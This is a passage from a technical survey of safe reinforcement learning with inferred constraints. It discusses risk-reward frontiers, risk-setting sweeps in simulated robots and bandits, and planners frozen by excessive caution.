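The curve stops because the car cannot hold a gap above 35 m, which is 3.75 standard deviations above the mean. A CVaR limit becomes impossible to meet sooner, at a tail fraction of about 0.00023. The difference between the gaps the two limits require shrinks as the limit tightens, from 3.2 m in the first row to 1.1 m at 0.001. Both this narrowing and the gaps in the lower rows depend on the thin tail of the Normal distribution.

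On any one road, the violation rate changes in a single step rather than along this smooth curve. If the true requirement is 25 m, the rate drops from 100% to zero as δ falls below about 10.6%.

### The slope as a price

The slope of the frontier shows how much reward the agent gives up for slightly more caution. At 26.6 m, an extra 10 cm lowers the reward by 0.1 points and the violation probability by about 0.26 percentage points, which works out at 39 points per violation avoided. A user who sets δ to 5% is therefore acting as if preventing one violation were worth 39 points. Setting δ to 0.1% implies a value about thirty times higher. Economists and optimisers call this value a shadow price or, as in *On sensitivity analysis for multicriteria optimization* (1988), a shadow cost.

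The last column of the table shows that each halving of δ reduces reward by less than the one before, even though each percentage point taken off δ reduces it by more. Both are true because halving a small probability removes far fewer percentage points than halving a large one.

A "knee" in the curve can look like a natural place to stop, but it may be a product of the axis scale. *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions* (Giovannelli, Raimundo and Vicente, 2025) describes a knee as a point where a small improvement in any objective causes a large deterioration in at least one other. When the violation probability is on a linear axis, the car's cost curve rises sharply as the probability approaches zero, but on a logarithmic axis it bends slightly the other way.

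### Jumps and randomised plans

The car can adjust its gap by any amount, but many agents have to choose between distinct routes. As δ varies, their reward stays constant until another route becomes acceptable, and then it jumps.

*Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) includes an example of planning a path across a map with obstacles. A cautious route had an expected length of 130.8 and a 0.64% risk of collision, while a shorter one had an expected length of 98.7 and a 2.28% risk. With a 2% limit on collision risk, the best single plan was still the cautious route, so every limit from 0.64% to 2% gives the same result. Raising the limit to 2.28% cuts the expected length by about a quarter. A sweep in steps of half a percentage point would show this jump but not the exact limit at which it occurs.

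Jumps can also occur when the options form a continuum. Go and colleagues restrict their method to convex costs, which have a single valley, because with other costs the best decision generally changes discontinuously.

Randomising between routes can fill in the missing part of the curve. At the 2% limit, Ono and colleagues' planner takes the short route with probability 83% and the cautious route otherwise. The expected length falls to 104.2 and the overall risk is exactly 2%. The agent makes this random choice once, at the start, so on most runs it follows a route whose calculated risk is above the limit.

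Randomising does not always help. Ono and colleagues prove that its benefit equals the duality gap, which is the difference between the cost of the best single plan and the best lower bound that a planner can get by adding a penalty for risk to the cost. The gap is zero on problems where the frontier of cost against risk is already convex. In their test on 200 random arrangements of obstacles, randomising reduced the cost in only 37, often by very little.

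A planner that can choose randomly between two plans can reach any point on the straight line between them. The curve of lost reward against safety is therefore convex, meaning that each further unit of safety gives up at least as much reward as the last. Schmid and colleagues show that mixing two deterministic policies is always enough when there is a single probability limit.

*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves that, for decision processes with finitely many states and actions, the achievable long-term returns form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape in which each corner is the return of a deterministic policy. With one reward and one constraint cost, the frontier is a chain of straight segments. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that a policy can reach any point along a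 segment by randomising in one state.

Those results concern average costs, but the chance of a violation during a run depends on the run's whole history. Schmid and colleagues handle this by adding a flag to the state that records whether the run has already left the safe set. With several possible constraints, the planner would need a flag for each. A drawback is that once a violation has occurred, the planner stops trying to avoid further ones and minimises only cost for the rest of the run.

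### Points that a weight cannot reach

Some points on the frontier are not optimal under any weight on risk. In Ono and colleagues' example, the cautious route is 32.1 units longer than the short route and lowers risk by 1.64 percentage points, or about 19.6 units of length per point. A planner takes the short route if its weight on risk is below that and the cautious route if the weight is higher. Suppose there were a third route with a length of 120 and a risk of 1.5%. It would be the best single plan under a 1.5% limit, but no weight would select it, because choosing randomly between the other two routes can give the same risk with an average length of 114.

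The textbook chapter *Multiobjective Optimization* gives the general rule that a weighted sum finds only the convex parts of a frontier. The alternative is to optimise one objective while limiting the others, and δ sets such a limit. A user who needs the intermediate points should therefore vary a limit rather than a weight.

This problem affects even the car. Suppose the car can close the gap completely and minimises the gap plus a penalty for each expected violation. If the penalty is below about 28 points, it drives bumper to bumper, because a near-certain violation adds less to the total than a useful gap would. Above that penalty, the gap jumps to 25.7 m, where the violation probability is 7.6%, and then grows gradually as the penalty rises. No penalty produces the gaps in the first two rows of the table, although limiting the violation probability to 50% or 10% produces them directly.

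Randomising would fill this part of the curve too, but few operators would accept the resulting behaviour. Under a 50% limit, the car could reduce its average gap from 20 m to 13.9 m by driving bumper to bumper on 46% of trips and keeping 25.7 m on the others. Schmid and colleagues warn about this kind of result, noting that when every safe action earns little reward, the optimal policy may recommend actions that are likely to violate the constraint, which they call "controversial" for many applications.

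### Flat ends and a steep middle

The frontier shows what is achievable, but a user setting the weight also needs to know how far each change moves the agent along it. Lefringhausen and colleagues describe the typical response as saturating, with most of the change happening at intermediate weights. At low weights, the penalty is too weak to affect the plan much. At high weights, the plan is already nearly as cautious as it can be, and the violation probability approaches a floor set by the remaining uncertainty.

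The car loses points linearly as the gap grows, which produces an extreme version of this, with a single jump at λ = 1. For a smoother response, suppose that the car loses $g^2/40$ points for a gap of $g$ metres, so that an extra metre loses it one point at 20 m and 1.5 points at 30 m. Dropping back by a metre lowers the CVaR by a metre whatever the tail fraction, so the best gap is 20λ metres, up to the maximum of 35 m.

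| Weight λ | Gap | Posterior violation probability ν |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 m | above 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 10 m | 99.4% |
| 0.8 | 16 m | 84% |
| 1.0 | 20 m | 50% |
| 1.2 | 24 m | 16% |
| 1.4 | 28 m | 2.3% |
| 1.6 | 32 m | 0.13% |
| 1.75 or more | 35 m | 0.009% |

At the upper flat end of the curve, raising λ from zero to 0.5 reduces the reward by 2.5 points and lowers the violation probability by less than one percentage point. The planner makes this trade because CVaR is better when the agent is 10 m too close than when it is 20 m too close, even though both are violations. A user who counts only violations gains almost nothing from giving up those 2.5 points.

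At the other end, more weight has no effect. The floor moves only if the car can hold a longer gap or learns more about the requirement. If more demonstrations halved the standard deviation to 2 m, the floor under the Normal posterior would be below one in a trillion.

In the steep middle, Lefringhausen and colleagues approximate the response by a power law,

$$\nu\approx c\,\lambda^{s},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \log\nu\approx\log c+s\log\lambda,$$

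where $s$ is negative. The exponent is an elasticity: with $s=-4$, raising the weight by 1% lowers the violation probability by about 4%. They use this relationship to choose the next weight to try, and assume that $s$ is negative because a heavier penalty on CVaR usually, though not always, reduces violations.

The power law holds only locally. For the car with the curved cost, $s$ is about −4 at λ = 1, −9 at λ = 1.2 and −17 at λ = 1.4, before dropping to zero at the floor. Suppose the user has tried λ = 1.2, found a violation probability of 16%, and wants 5%. Using the slope at that point, the power law gives λ = 1.36, where the true violation probability is 3.5%. A second step, using the slope at the new point, brings it to 4.9%. Extrapolating in one step from the flat part of the curve would be far less accurate, because the slope there gives almost no information about the middle.

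Before any trial, the two ends of the frontier also limit how wide the search has to be. If the planner penalises violation probability at a price of λ points, Schmid and colleagues show that

$$C_\lambda-C_{\min}\le\lambda\,(\nu_{\max}-\nu_\lambda) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nu_\lambda-\nu_{\min}\le\frac{C_{\max}-C_\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

Here $C_{\min}$ and $\nu_{\max}$ are the cost and violation probability of the lowest-cost plan, $C_{\max}$ and $\nu_{\min}$ are those of the safest plan, and $C_\lambda$ and $\nu_\lambda$ are those of the plan chosen at λ. For the car with its original straight-line cost, $C_{\max}$ is 35 points. The values of λ worth examining lie between one point, which raises the cost by at most one point above $C_{\min}$, and 35,000 points, which guarantees a violation probability within 0.1 percentage points of $\nu_{\min}$.

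Over a range that wide, it is better to multiply the weight at each step, because equal steps would put nearly all the trials at the cautious end. The points will still be unevenly spaced along the frontier, according to *Multiobjective Optimization*. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a sweep of eight penalty weights from 0.3 to 1,000, each roughly three times the last. The researchers wanted the largest weight up to which the agent kept more than 75% of the return it earned without a penalty. In one navigation task, no weight qualified, because even 0.3 reduced the agent's return by at least a quarter. A user who wanted a milder trade-off there would have to try weights below 0.3.

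## Measuring the curve in simulation

The curves calculated so far describe the agent's beliefs about the constraint. A researcher can measure how often the agent breaks the real constraint by writing one into a simulated world, hiding it from the agent and counting the violations.

### How to run a sweep

1. Choose a true constraint and generate a set of demonstrations that obey it.
2. Choose the risk settings to test, including one so permissive that the constraint has no effect.
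3. At each setting, replan with the same posterior. If the setting also affects how the agent learns the constraint, retrain the agent on the same demonstrations.
4. Run each finished policy many times with learning switched off. Record the total reward and whether the run broke the true constraint.
5. Repeat everything with new random seeds and new sets of demonstrations, and if possible with new true constraints.
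6. Plot average reward against violation rate, label each point with its setting, and show the spread along both axes.

The fifth step needs more repetition than one might expect. Suppose a researcher tests the car on 20 simulated roads, whose required gaps are spread as the posterior predicts, and simulates 1,000 trips on each. With δ at 5%, the car keeps a gap of 26.6 m, so on any one road it breaks the constraint on every trip or on none. The 20,000 trips therefore provide only 20 independent observations. The standard error of the estimated violation rate is 4.9 percentage points, compared with the 0.15 points obtained by wrongly treating every trip as independent. The chance of seeing no violations on any of the 20 roads is 36%.

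Learning algorithms also add variation between random seeds, which a plot of averages alone would hide. In a task with a simulated hopping robot, the method of Zhang and colleagues broke the constraint on an average of 17.6 steps per 1,000-step run, with a standard deviation of 21.2 across ten seeds.

The curve is easier to interpret alongside results from a planner that knows the true constraint. Zhang and colleagues gave a planner the true map of four mazes. In three of them, it still spent 1.8%, 3.2% and 6.0% of its steps in forbidden areas because its controller cut corners. Violations at that level do not come from errors about the constraint.

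Xu and Liu also gave agents the true constraint, to isolate the effect of randomness. They compared a limit on average cost with a CVaR limit at a tail fraction of 25%. The CVaR limit reduced violations in most cases but sometimes made the agent too cautious to collect much reward. In a separate test, their agents had to infer the constraint in three grid worlds where a random action occasionally replaced the chosen one. Reducing the chance of a random action from 1% to 0.1% barely changed the violation rate in the hardest grid world, which went from 34% to 38%, so random actions were probably not the main cause of the violations.

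The other reference point is an agent with no constraint, trained with the same algorithm as the constrained agent. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, tested several methods on simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, including variational inverse constrained reinforcement learning (VICRL), an earlier method that learns a distribution over constraints. In one navigation task, VICRL's average safety cost was 63.0, compared with 57.2 for an unconstrained agent with the same algorithm and settings. That difference is well within the spread across VICRL's three seeds. Another agent that ignored safety had a cost of 49.2, but it was trained with a different algorithm, so the gap between it and VICRL can't be attributed to the constraints alone.

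The curve also depends on how reward is defined. Subramanian and colleagues count only the reward from runs without a violation, while Xu and Liu count the reward up to the first violation. Suppose one setting earns 1,000 points per run and breaks the constraint on 40% of runs, while a stricter one earns 800 points and breaks it on 10%. If every run that breaks the constraint counts as zero, the averages become 600 and 720, and the stricter setting appears better on both axes. Plotting total reward against the violation rate avoids counting violations twice.

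### Learning a constraint at a chosen confidence level

Subramanian and colleagues swept the confidence level of a method built for that purpose, which they call confidence-aware inverse constrained reinforcement learning. It assigns each trajectory ξ a feasibility φ(ξ) between zero and one, which they interpret as the fraction of people who would judge the trajectory safe. The agent does not know this fraction, so it describes its uncertainty with a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for unknown proportions:

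$$\phi(\xi)\sim\mathrm{Beta}(a,b).$$

Here $a-1$ and $b-1$ act as counts of evidence that the trajectory is feasible and infeasible, respectively. A neural network compares the trajectory with each demonstration and outputs two numbers between zero and one, which are that demonstration's contributions to the two counts.

The user's confidence level, 1 − δ, then determines a cautious estimate φ*, which the true feasibility equals or exceeds with that probability:

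$$P\big(\phi(\xi)\ge\phi^*(\xi)\big)=1-\delta .$$

φ* is the δ-quantile of the Beta distribution. At 90% confidence it is the 10% quantile, and at 50% confidence it is the median. The agent treats 1 − φ* as the trajectory's cost.

The table shows φ* for a trajectory that closely matches some number of demonstrations, with no evidence against it.

| Matching demonstrations | 30% confidence | 50% | 70% | 90% |
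|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 19 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 150 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.985 |

A trajectory's estimated cost rises with the confidence level and falls as evidence accumulates. Suppose the agent's cost budget is 0.01. A trajectory that matches all 150 demonstrations is within budget at 70% confidence, where its estimated cost is 0.008, but not at 90%, where it is 0.015.

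Training starts with a random policy and a random network, then repeats three steps:

1. Train the policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected cost, 1 − φ*, within a small budget. (The printed algorithm puts the upper limit on φ* itself, which appears to be a slip.)
2. Adjust the network to make the demonstrations more likely. This uses the likelihood of Scobee and Sastry, with φ* in place of the strict rule that a trajectory is either allowed or forbidden.
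3. Recalculate φ* from the adjusted network at the chosen confidence level.

The second step raises φ* for the demonstrations and lowers it for the current policy's trajectories. If the policy finds a high-reward route that no expert took, the network gradually marks it as infeasible, and the policy learns to avoid it in the next round of training. Subramanian and colleagues look up the quantile in a numerical table because the Beta distribution has no simple formula for it.

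The confidence level is part of the likelihood, so changing it changes the fitted distribution as well as the quantile. Training pushes φ* upwards on the demonstrations at every confidence level, and at 90% it can do this by fitting a narrower distribution, which would offset some of the extra caution. Learning a single posterior and replanning at each confidence level would vary only the risk setting.

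The direction of the quantile is also easy to get wrong. In a driving example, Subramanian and colleagues describe the 90% setting as finding a gap that the true minimum safe gap equals or exceeds 90% of the time. Under the posterior for the car in the earlier examples, that gap is 14.9 m, which is too short 90% of the time. By their definition of confidence, the gap should be long enough 90% of the time, which makes it 25.1 m.

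### The sweep on Blocked Walker

Subramanian and colleagues ran their sweep on Blocked Walker, a simulated two-legged robot that can walk backwards more easily than forwards. The hidden constraint forbids it from going more than three units behind the origin. They gave the agent 150 demonstrations and trained it at confidence levels of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

Both the violation rate and the reward fell as the confidence level rose. The researchers published the results as training curves, without a table of values, so the sweep is better evidence for the direction of the trade-off than for its slope. They also concluded that the learned constraint was strict enough at all four confidence levels, which is a separate question from whether a stated confidence level implies a particular violation rate.

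The lowest risk level in the sweep is 10%, which is still high for many uses. At the same four levels, the car's gap would range from 17.9 m to 25.1 m. Lowering δ from 10% to 0.1% would add another 7.3 m, about as much as the entire sweep.

Across their simulated robots, Subramanian and colleagues found that confidence levels of 70–80% gave the best balance between violations and reward. They used the same tasks to compare methods, so this finding may not hold elsewhere. Violations in these simulations also harm nobody, and the experiments give no reason to think that a driver or a surgeon should accept the corresponding δ of 20–30%.

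At 70% confidence, the violation rate during training fell below 30% on four of the five simulated robots. The exception was Biased Pendulum, in which a cart balances a pole and earns more reward by moving left. The reward rises from 0.1 to 1 per step as the cart moves from position 0 to −0.01, and the constraint forbids positions beyond −0.015. The cart must therefore stay within a strip 0.005 wide to earn the full reward without violating the constraint.

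Subramanian and colleagues say only that all such methods struggle in this task. The reason may be the random noise they added to the state at every step, which has a standard deviation of 0.2, or 40 times the width of the strip. If the noise affects the cart's position directly, a cart in the middle of the strip has nearly a 50% chance of crossing the limit on the next step. More confidence about where the limit lies would prevent this only by keeping the cart far from the strip. In Blocked Walker, by contrast, the limit is 15 standard deviations from the origin.

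### Moving along the curve and shifting it

A user who wants more reward can accept more risk, which moves the agent along its existing curve, or collect more demonstrations, which can shift the curve.

Subramanian and colleagues tested the second option by fixing the confidence level at 80% and training on 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations. On Blocked Walker, the violation rate eventually fell below 20% in all three cases, and the reward rose with the number of demonstrations. They found the same pattern on three other robots, but on Biased Pendulum the violation rate stayed high.

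The Beta distribution shows how this can happen. At 80% confidence, a trajectory that matches all of 100 demonstrations has a cost of 0.016, while one that matches all of 300 has a cost of 0.005. With a budget of 0.01, the agent could follow only the second.

The same choice is easy to calculate for the car if we assume, as before, that four times as many demonstrations halve the standard deviation, and that the average requirement stays at 20 m.

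| Demonstrations | Gap | Posterior violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Original number | 26.6 m | 5% |
| Original number | 23.3 m | 21% |
| Four times as many | 23.3 m | 5% |
| Four times as many | 26.6 m | 0.05% |

Without new data, shortening the gap by 3.3 m raises the risk from 5% to 21%. With four times as many demonstrations, the car can shorten its gap by the same amount at no extra risk. It could instead keep the original gap and reduce the risk by a factor of about 100.

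The longer the agent will use the data, the more worthwhile it is to collect. If the car starts with $n$ demonstrations and keeps δ at 5%, one more demonstration raises its reward by about $3.3/n$ points per trip. With 100 demonstrations, that is 0.033 points. If collecting a demonstration is as bad as losing 10 points, the car would need about 300 trips to make up the loss. The benefit shrinks as data accumulates, since the next fourfold increase in data would shorten the gap by only 1.6 m.

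Collecting more demonstrations is the better choice when the agent will make many runs and the demonstrations address what it is unsure about. It helps little when violations come mainly from randomness in the world, or when the agent is unsure about routes an expert would avoid anyway.

Subramanian and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule. The user chooses a confidence level and a target reward, then collects demonstrations until the agent reaches the target. They tested targets from 1,000 to 2,000 points on Blocked Walker at 80% confidence, and higher targets required more demonstrations. Collection may stop when a batch happens to make the constraint look too loose, which raises the reward. Relearning the constraint from a fresh set of demonstrations of the same size would be a useful check.

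### More demonstrations from people

Papadopoulos and Vouros got a less encouraging result with human demonstrators. They collected 40 safe demonstrations of each task by keyboard, then enlarged the sets for two tasks to 80, 160 and 320. With more demonstrations, nearly all the algorithms they tested generally had a worse trade-off between reward and safety. On an object-pushing task, their own method, SafeQIL, had an average safety cost of 57 with 40 demonstrations, 100 with 160, and 77 with 320.

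The researchers suggest that the demonstrator's strategy drifted. They recorded the larger sets over several days, and the person may have handled the same arrangement of obstacles differently in different sessions. An algorithm that infers one constraint from all these demonstrations may put it in the wrong place. In the navigation task, however, SafeQIL's average trade-off improved up to 160 demonstrations before becoming much worse at 320.

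Differences in tuning may also explain some of these results. Papadopoulos and Vouros retuned each algorithm for every dataset size, including a regularisation weight in VICRL. VICRL's results show a clearer pattern when sorted by that weight than when sorted by the number of demonstrations.

| Task | Regularisation weight | Demonstrations | Average safety cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
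| Pushing | 0.1 | 40 | 55.8 | −9.1 |
| Pushing | 0.2 | 320 | 97.1 | −7.2 |
| Pushing | 0.4 | 160 | 145.7 | 0.4 |
| Pushing | 0.6 | 80 | 195.6 | −0.6 |
| Navigation | 0.1 | 80 | 33.0 | 0.4 |
| Navigation | 0.2 | 320 | 54.8 | 12.8 |
| Navigation | 0.6 | 40 | 63.0 | 21.9 |
| Navigation | 0.7 | 160 | 62.9 | 21.1 |

In both tasks, safety cost and reward generally rose with the weight. The retuning may therefore have moved VICRL along its curve, in which case we could not tell how the extra data shifted that curve. This is only a plausible reading, because each result comes from three seeds and the standard deviations for the safety cost range from 11 to 90. To measure the effect of data, a researcher should hold the risk setting fixed, as Subramanian and colleagues did, or run a full sweep at each dataset size.

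### The exploding bandit

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* describes a sweep of two risk settings in a much simpler world, a bandit, where an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, without knowing how much reward each one gives. This bandit has ten arms, each with a known list of ten features that are either present or absent. A hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determines which features count. An arm's average reward is the number of features it has that count, and each reward varies around this average with a standard deviation of one.

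If a single payment exceeds a fixed threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Reward conflicts with safety because the best-paying arms are also the most likely to cause an explosion. An episode lasts at most 25 steps. The agent initially treats all 1,024 possible hidden vectors as equally probable and updates its posterior after each payment. It chooses arms at random but favours those with a higher expected reward.

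Before each choice, a guardrail blocks every arm whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a harm cut-off, $C$. If it blocks all ten arms, the episode ends. The researchers compared several ways of estimating that chance, including an average over the posterior, and used the correct value from the true vector as a reference.

The guardrail with two settings uses the highest estimate among the plausible vectors. It ranks the vectors from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the running total up to and including it, where α is a plausibility cut-off. If three vectors have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the second makes up 37.5% of its running total and the third 20%, so with an α of 0.3 the guardrail keeps the first two. As with the plausibility cut-off κ described earlier, a smaller α is more cautious.

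All 1,024 vectors are equally probable at the start, so even an α that seems small discards most of them. An α of 0.1 keeps only ten, chosen arbitrarily. Keeping them all requires an α below about 0.001, and the paper's theoretical guarantee requires an even lower value.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail at different values of $C$. With α close to one, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. With α close to zero, it blocked nearly everything, even when $C$ was high. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like the guardrail that averaged over the posterior, sometimes with less reward and more explosions, and sometimes with more reward and fewer explosions.

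Even the guardrail given the true vector allowed many explosions at $C$ = 0.1, because a 10% risk at every step would mean a 93% chance of an explosion within 25 steps.

Loosening α at first increased both the reward and the number of explosions. At $C$ = 0.1, however, the reward began to fall once α was high enough, because early explosions made the agent lose the rest of the episode. We can use the rules of the game to calculate how strong this effect can be. The threshold is about 4.1 if the researchers set it to the average reward of the best arm across randomly drawn bandits. An agent that kept choosing the same arm would then get the following results.

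| Arm's average reward | Chance of explosion per step | Average steps played | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 24.7 | 25 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 20.3 | 41 |
| 3 | 14% | 7.2 | 22 |
| 4 | 46% | 2.2 | 9 |

Letting the agent use arms with a reward of 2 instead of 1 increases its total reward, but also allowing arms with a reward of 3 or 4 reduces it, because the agent prefers those arms and soon sets off an explosion. With $C$ at 10%, a guardrail with accurate estimates would block them. At a high α, the guardrail relies on only a few vectors and can underestimate the risk, as it usually did in a separate test with arms that had a 50% chance of exploding.

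This is consistent with the earlier result that a looser limit cannot lower the best available reward, because that result applies to an agent that finds the best plan for the whole episode. The bandit agent considers only the next reward and ignores the later reward it would lose in an explosion. A planner that counted that loss would avoid the arm with a reward of 4 even without a guardrail.

When reward falls as violations rise in a sweep, the user can rule out the more permissive settings without deciding how much a violation matters. If both α and $C$ are varied, this is easiest to see on a plot with one curve for each value of α and points along it for different values of $C$. The user then has to weigh reward against violations only for the points on the outer edge of all the curves.

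### Comparing methods without a sweep

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) and Zhang and colleagues (2026) report one result per method and task, not results across a range of risk levels. One result can be enough when one method earns more reward with fewer violations. On a simulated four-legged robot with limited joint speeds, Zhang and colleagues' method earned 2,449 points with 15 violating steps per run, while the main earlier method they compared it with earned 2,265 points with 82 violating steps.

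In another of their tasks, which limited the robot's forward speed, the new method earned 1,130 points with 3 violating steps, and the earlier method earned 1,257 points with 88. Most users would probably prefer the new method's result. But the comparison does not show whether the earlier method could have been as safe at a stricter setting, or how much reward it would have lost.

Zhang and colleagues could have tested this fairly quickly. Their method scores each state and treats those above a cut-off as forbidden, so they could have traced a curve by changing the cut-off and retraining only the policy. They report that one seed takes 5–10 minutes, so even if they repeated all the training, eight cut-offs with ten seeds each would take at most 14 hours per task. Sweeps of the confidence-aware method take much longer. Subramanian and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots took an average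 of 80 hours on a machine with two graphics processors, which may be why they swept only four settings on one robot.

### What synthetic experts cannot show

In their robot simulations, Subramanian and colleagues used trained agents as the experts. They taught the agents the true constraint, ran them, and kept only the trajectories that did not break it. The demonstrations therefore contained no violations, and the experts pursued exactly the reward that the learner assumed. Subramanian and colleagues list the assumption of infallible experts as a limitation of their method. A human expert may occasionally break the constraint or avoid a route for reasons unrelated to safety, and the learner could wrongly treat either as evidence about the constraint.

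Errors in the assumed reward can greatly increase violations. Zhang and colleagues replaced the exact reward in their method with a neural network's prediction of it. The average number of violating steps per run rose on all five robots, and went from 15 to 89 on the four-legged robot with limited joint speeds. Training the network to match the true reward's slope as well as its value reduced violations on every robot, but this requires knowing the true reward.

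The true constraint in these simulations is also unusually simple. In Blocked Walker it is a limit on one coordinate, and in the exploding bandit the true vector is always one of the 1,024 that the agent considers. A sweep in such a simulation cannot show how the agent would behave if its posterior left out the true constraint. Subramanian and colleagues repeated the sweep over 50 seeds, but this does not test how the results depend on the constraint, because the limit stays in the same place each time.

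Using real demonstrations does not fully solve this problem. Subramanian and colleagues also tested their method on a motorway task based on recordings of human drivers, where it produced fewer violations and more reward than the alternatives. But researchers had chosen the constraint, a minimum distance of 20 m, so any closer approach counted as a violation, whether or not the recorded drivers would have considered it unsafe.

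## Testing the cautious and permissive ends

Users often want a stricter setting than researchers have tested. Subramanian and colleagues, for example, tested no risk level below 10%, while someone responsible for a vehicle might ask for 0.1%. At such a strict setting, the agent may have almost no permitted actions, and its plan depends on details of the posterior that hardly matter at 10%. At the permissive end, the agent plans as though it knew the constraint.

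### How caution brings an agent to a standstill

Roboticists call the extreme case of caution the freezing robot problem. In a dense crowd, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes pointless manoeuvres. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes this partly to an "uncertainty explosion": the robot avoids everywhere that each nearby person might go, and together those areas cover all the free space. Performance can suffer even at crowd densities too low to freeze the robot. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites one study in which performance became three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot did not freeze until the density reached 0.55.

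An agent with an inferred constraint can be unable to act because its demonstrations cover too little. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* that in most realistic settings, such as a robot arm in a cluttered home, the agent cannot handle this uncertainty by satisfying every constraint that the demonstrations leave possible. The region that all these constraints permit may be tiny, or split into pieces with no path between them.

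Having to satisfy many constraints at once makes this worse. Suppose a robot has to drive through a doorway with 40 cm to spare on each side, and the position of each doorpost is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 20 cm. Even if the robot drives down the middle, it has a 2.3% chance of hitting each post, or a 4.5% chance of hitting at least one if the errors are independent, so a 5% risk limit allows the trip but a 4% limit forbids it. If the route has five such doorways, even the safest drive has a 21% chance of a collision, and no plan meets either limit.

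A more accurate way of combining the risks would not help here. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) divides one risk allowance among many limits using Boole's inequality, which would put the risk of the five doorways at 23%. *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2026) instead combines several limits into one by taking whichever the plan exceeds most. This avoids the approximation, but the true risk is still 21%.

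Physical bounds can also rule out every safe plan. Chou, Ozay and Berenson simulated a quadrotor carrying a payload of unknown weight past an obstacle of unknown size. One demonstration showed that a control effort of 97.85 was safe, but the true maximum could be anywhere from there to 100. No flight could reach the goal within the 30 time steps allowed while avoiding every possible obstacle and staying within every possible effort limit. Their planner therefore searched for the smallest risk at which any plan existed. The resulting plan flew over all the possible obstacles but used more effort than some of the possible limits allowed.

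Sometimes a stronger safety action is also less predictable. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, study a cruise controller that learns how a real car differs from its model and subtracts a multiple of the remaining uncertainty from its predicted safety. The uncertainty depends on the control input as well as on the car's state. Suppose the car needs one more unit of safety margin, and each unit of braking adds one on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4. With a buffer of $k$ standard deviations, the braking $u$ has to satisfy

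$$u-0.4\,k\,u\ge 1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u\ge\frac{1}{1-0.4k}.$$

A buffer of one standard deviation requires 1.7 units of braking, and a buffer of two requires 5. At 2.5 standard deviations (a risk of 0.6%) or more, no amount of braking is enough, because each extra unit adds at least as much to the buffer as to the margin. If the brakes can supply only four units, the planner cannot meet a risk limit below about 3%. Castañeda and colleagues derive the exact conditions under which at least one control passes the test at a given moment. These conditions depend on the data collected, so the remedy in this example is to learn more about the brakes.

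Some agents stop even though an acceptable plan exists. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a robot that replans at every tick and each time rates waiting slightly better than committing to either of two similar routes. If waiting one tick loses 0.1 points and committing loses 0.2, the robot keeps waiting and has lost 10 points after 100 ticks. Loosening the risk level may not fix this, but a rule that makes the robot stick with a choice for a minimum time would.

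The effect of a strict limit depends on whether doing nothing is safe. A warehouse robot can stand still and never break a rule, much like the bandit whose guardrail blocked nearly every arm. A car on a motorway can't safely stop, so if no plan meets the limit, its planner has to report this instead of silently choosing a plan that exceeds it.

### Learning a constraint from where demonstrations touch it

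Chou, Wang and Berenson, whose planner computes the risk of a whole trajectory at once, also measured how much of the world their agent wrongly treats as forbidden. Their method assumes that the demonstrator is minimising a known cost function, such as path length, and that no small change to the path would reduce that cost. Such a path bends only where something forces it to, so if neither the car's steering nor any other known limit can explain a bend, the path must be touching the unknown constraint there.

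The mathematical version uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which hold at any such optimum. Let the unknown constraint be $g(x)\le 0$. Apart from terms for the known limits, the conditions are

$$\nabla c+\lambda\nabla g=0,\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad \lambda\,g=0,$$

where $c$ is the demonstrator's cost and λ measures how hard the constraint pushes on the path. The last condition means that the constraint can push only where the path touches it, at $g=0$. The method then has four steps:

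1. At each point of each demonstration, try to satisfy the conditions with λ set to zero. If that is impossible, the path touches the constraint there.
2. At those points, find the direction in which the constraint must be pushing. The conditions reveal this direction but not the strength of the push.
3. Discard any point where a different direction would also satisfy the conditions.
4. Fit a Gaussian process that is zero at the remaining points and increases in the direction opposite to the push, which leads into the forbidden region. A penalty during training discourages it from marking the demonstrations themselves as unsafe.

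The method can miss contacts. A straight path along a flat boundary does not bend, so the first step does not detect the contact. Where the demonstrator's path does not touch the constraint, it shows only that those points are allowed.

The resulting posterior has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ at every location. To test its accuracy, Chou, Wang and Berenson treated a location as safe if

$$\mu+k\sigma\le 0,$$

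and compared the answers with the true constraint for several buffers $k$. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of states that the agent wrongly treats as safe, and the second is the false-unsafe rate, the percentage it wrongly treats as forbidden.

| Task | Demonstrations | No buffer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 2.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a cup | 4 | 0.004 / 0.02 | 0 / 1.3 | 0 / 3.5 | 0 / 4.7 |
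| Car on hilly ground | 9 | 1.74 / 0.4 | 0.32 / 58.8 | 0.07 / 64.8 | 0.04 / 66.3 |
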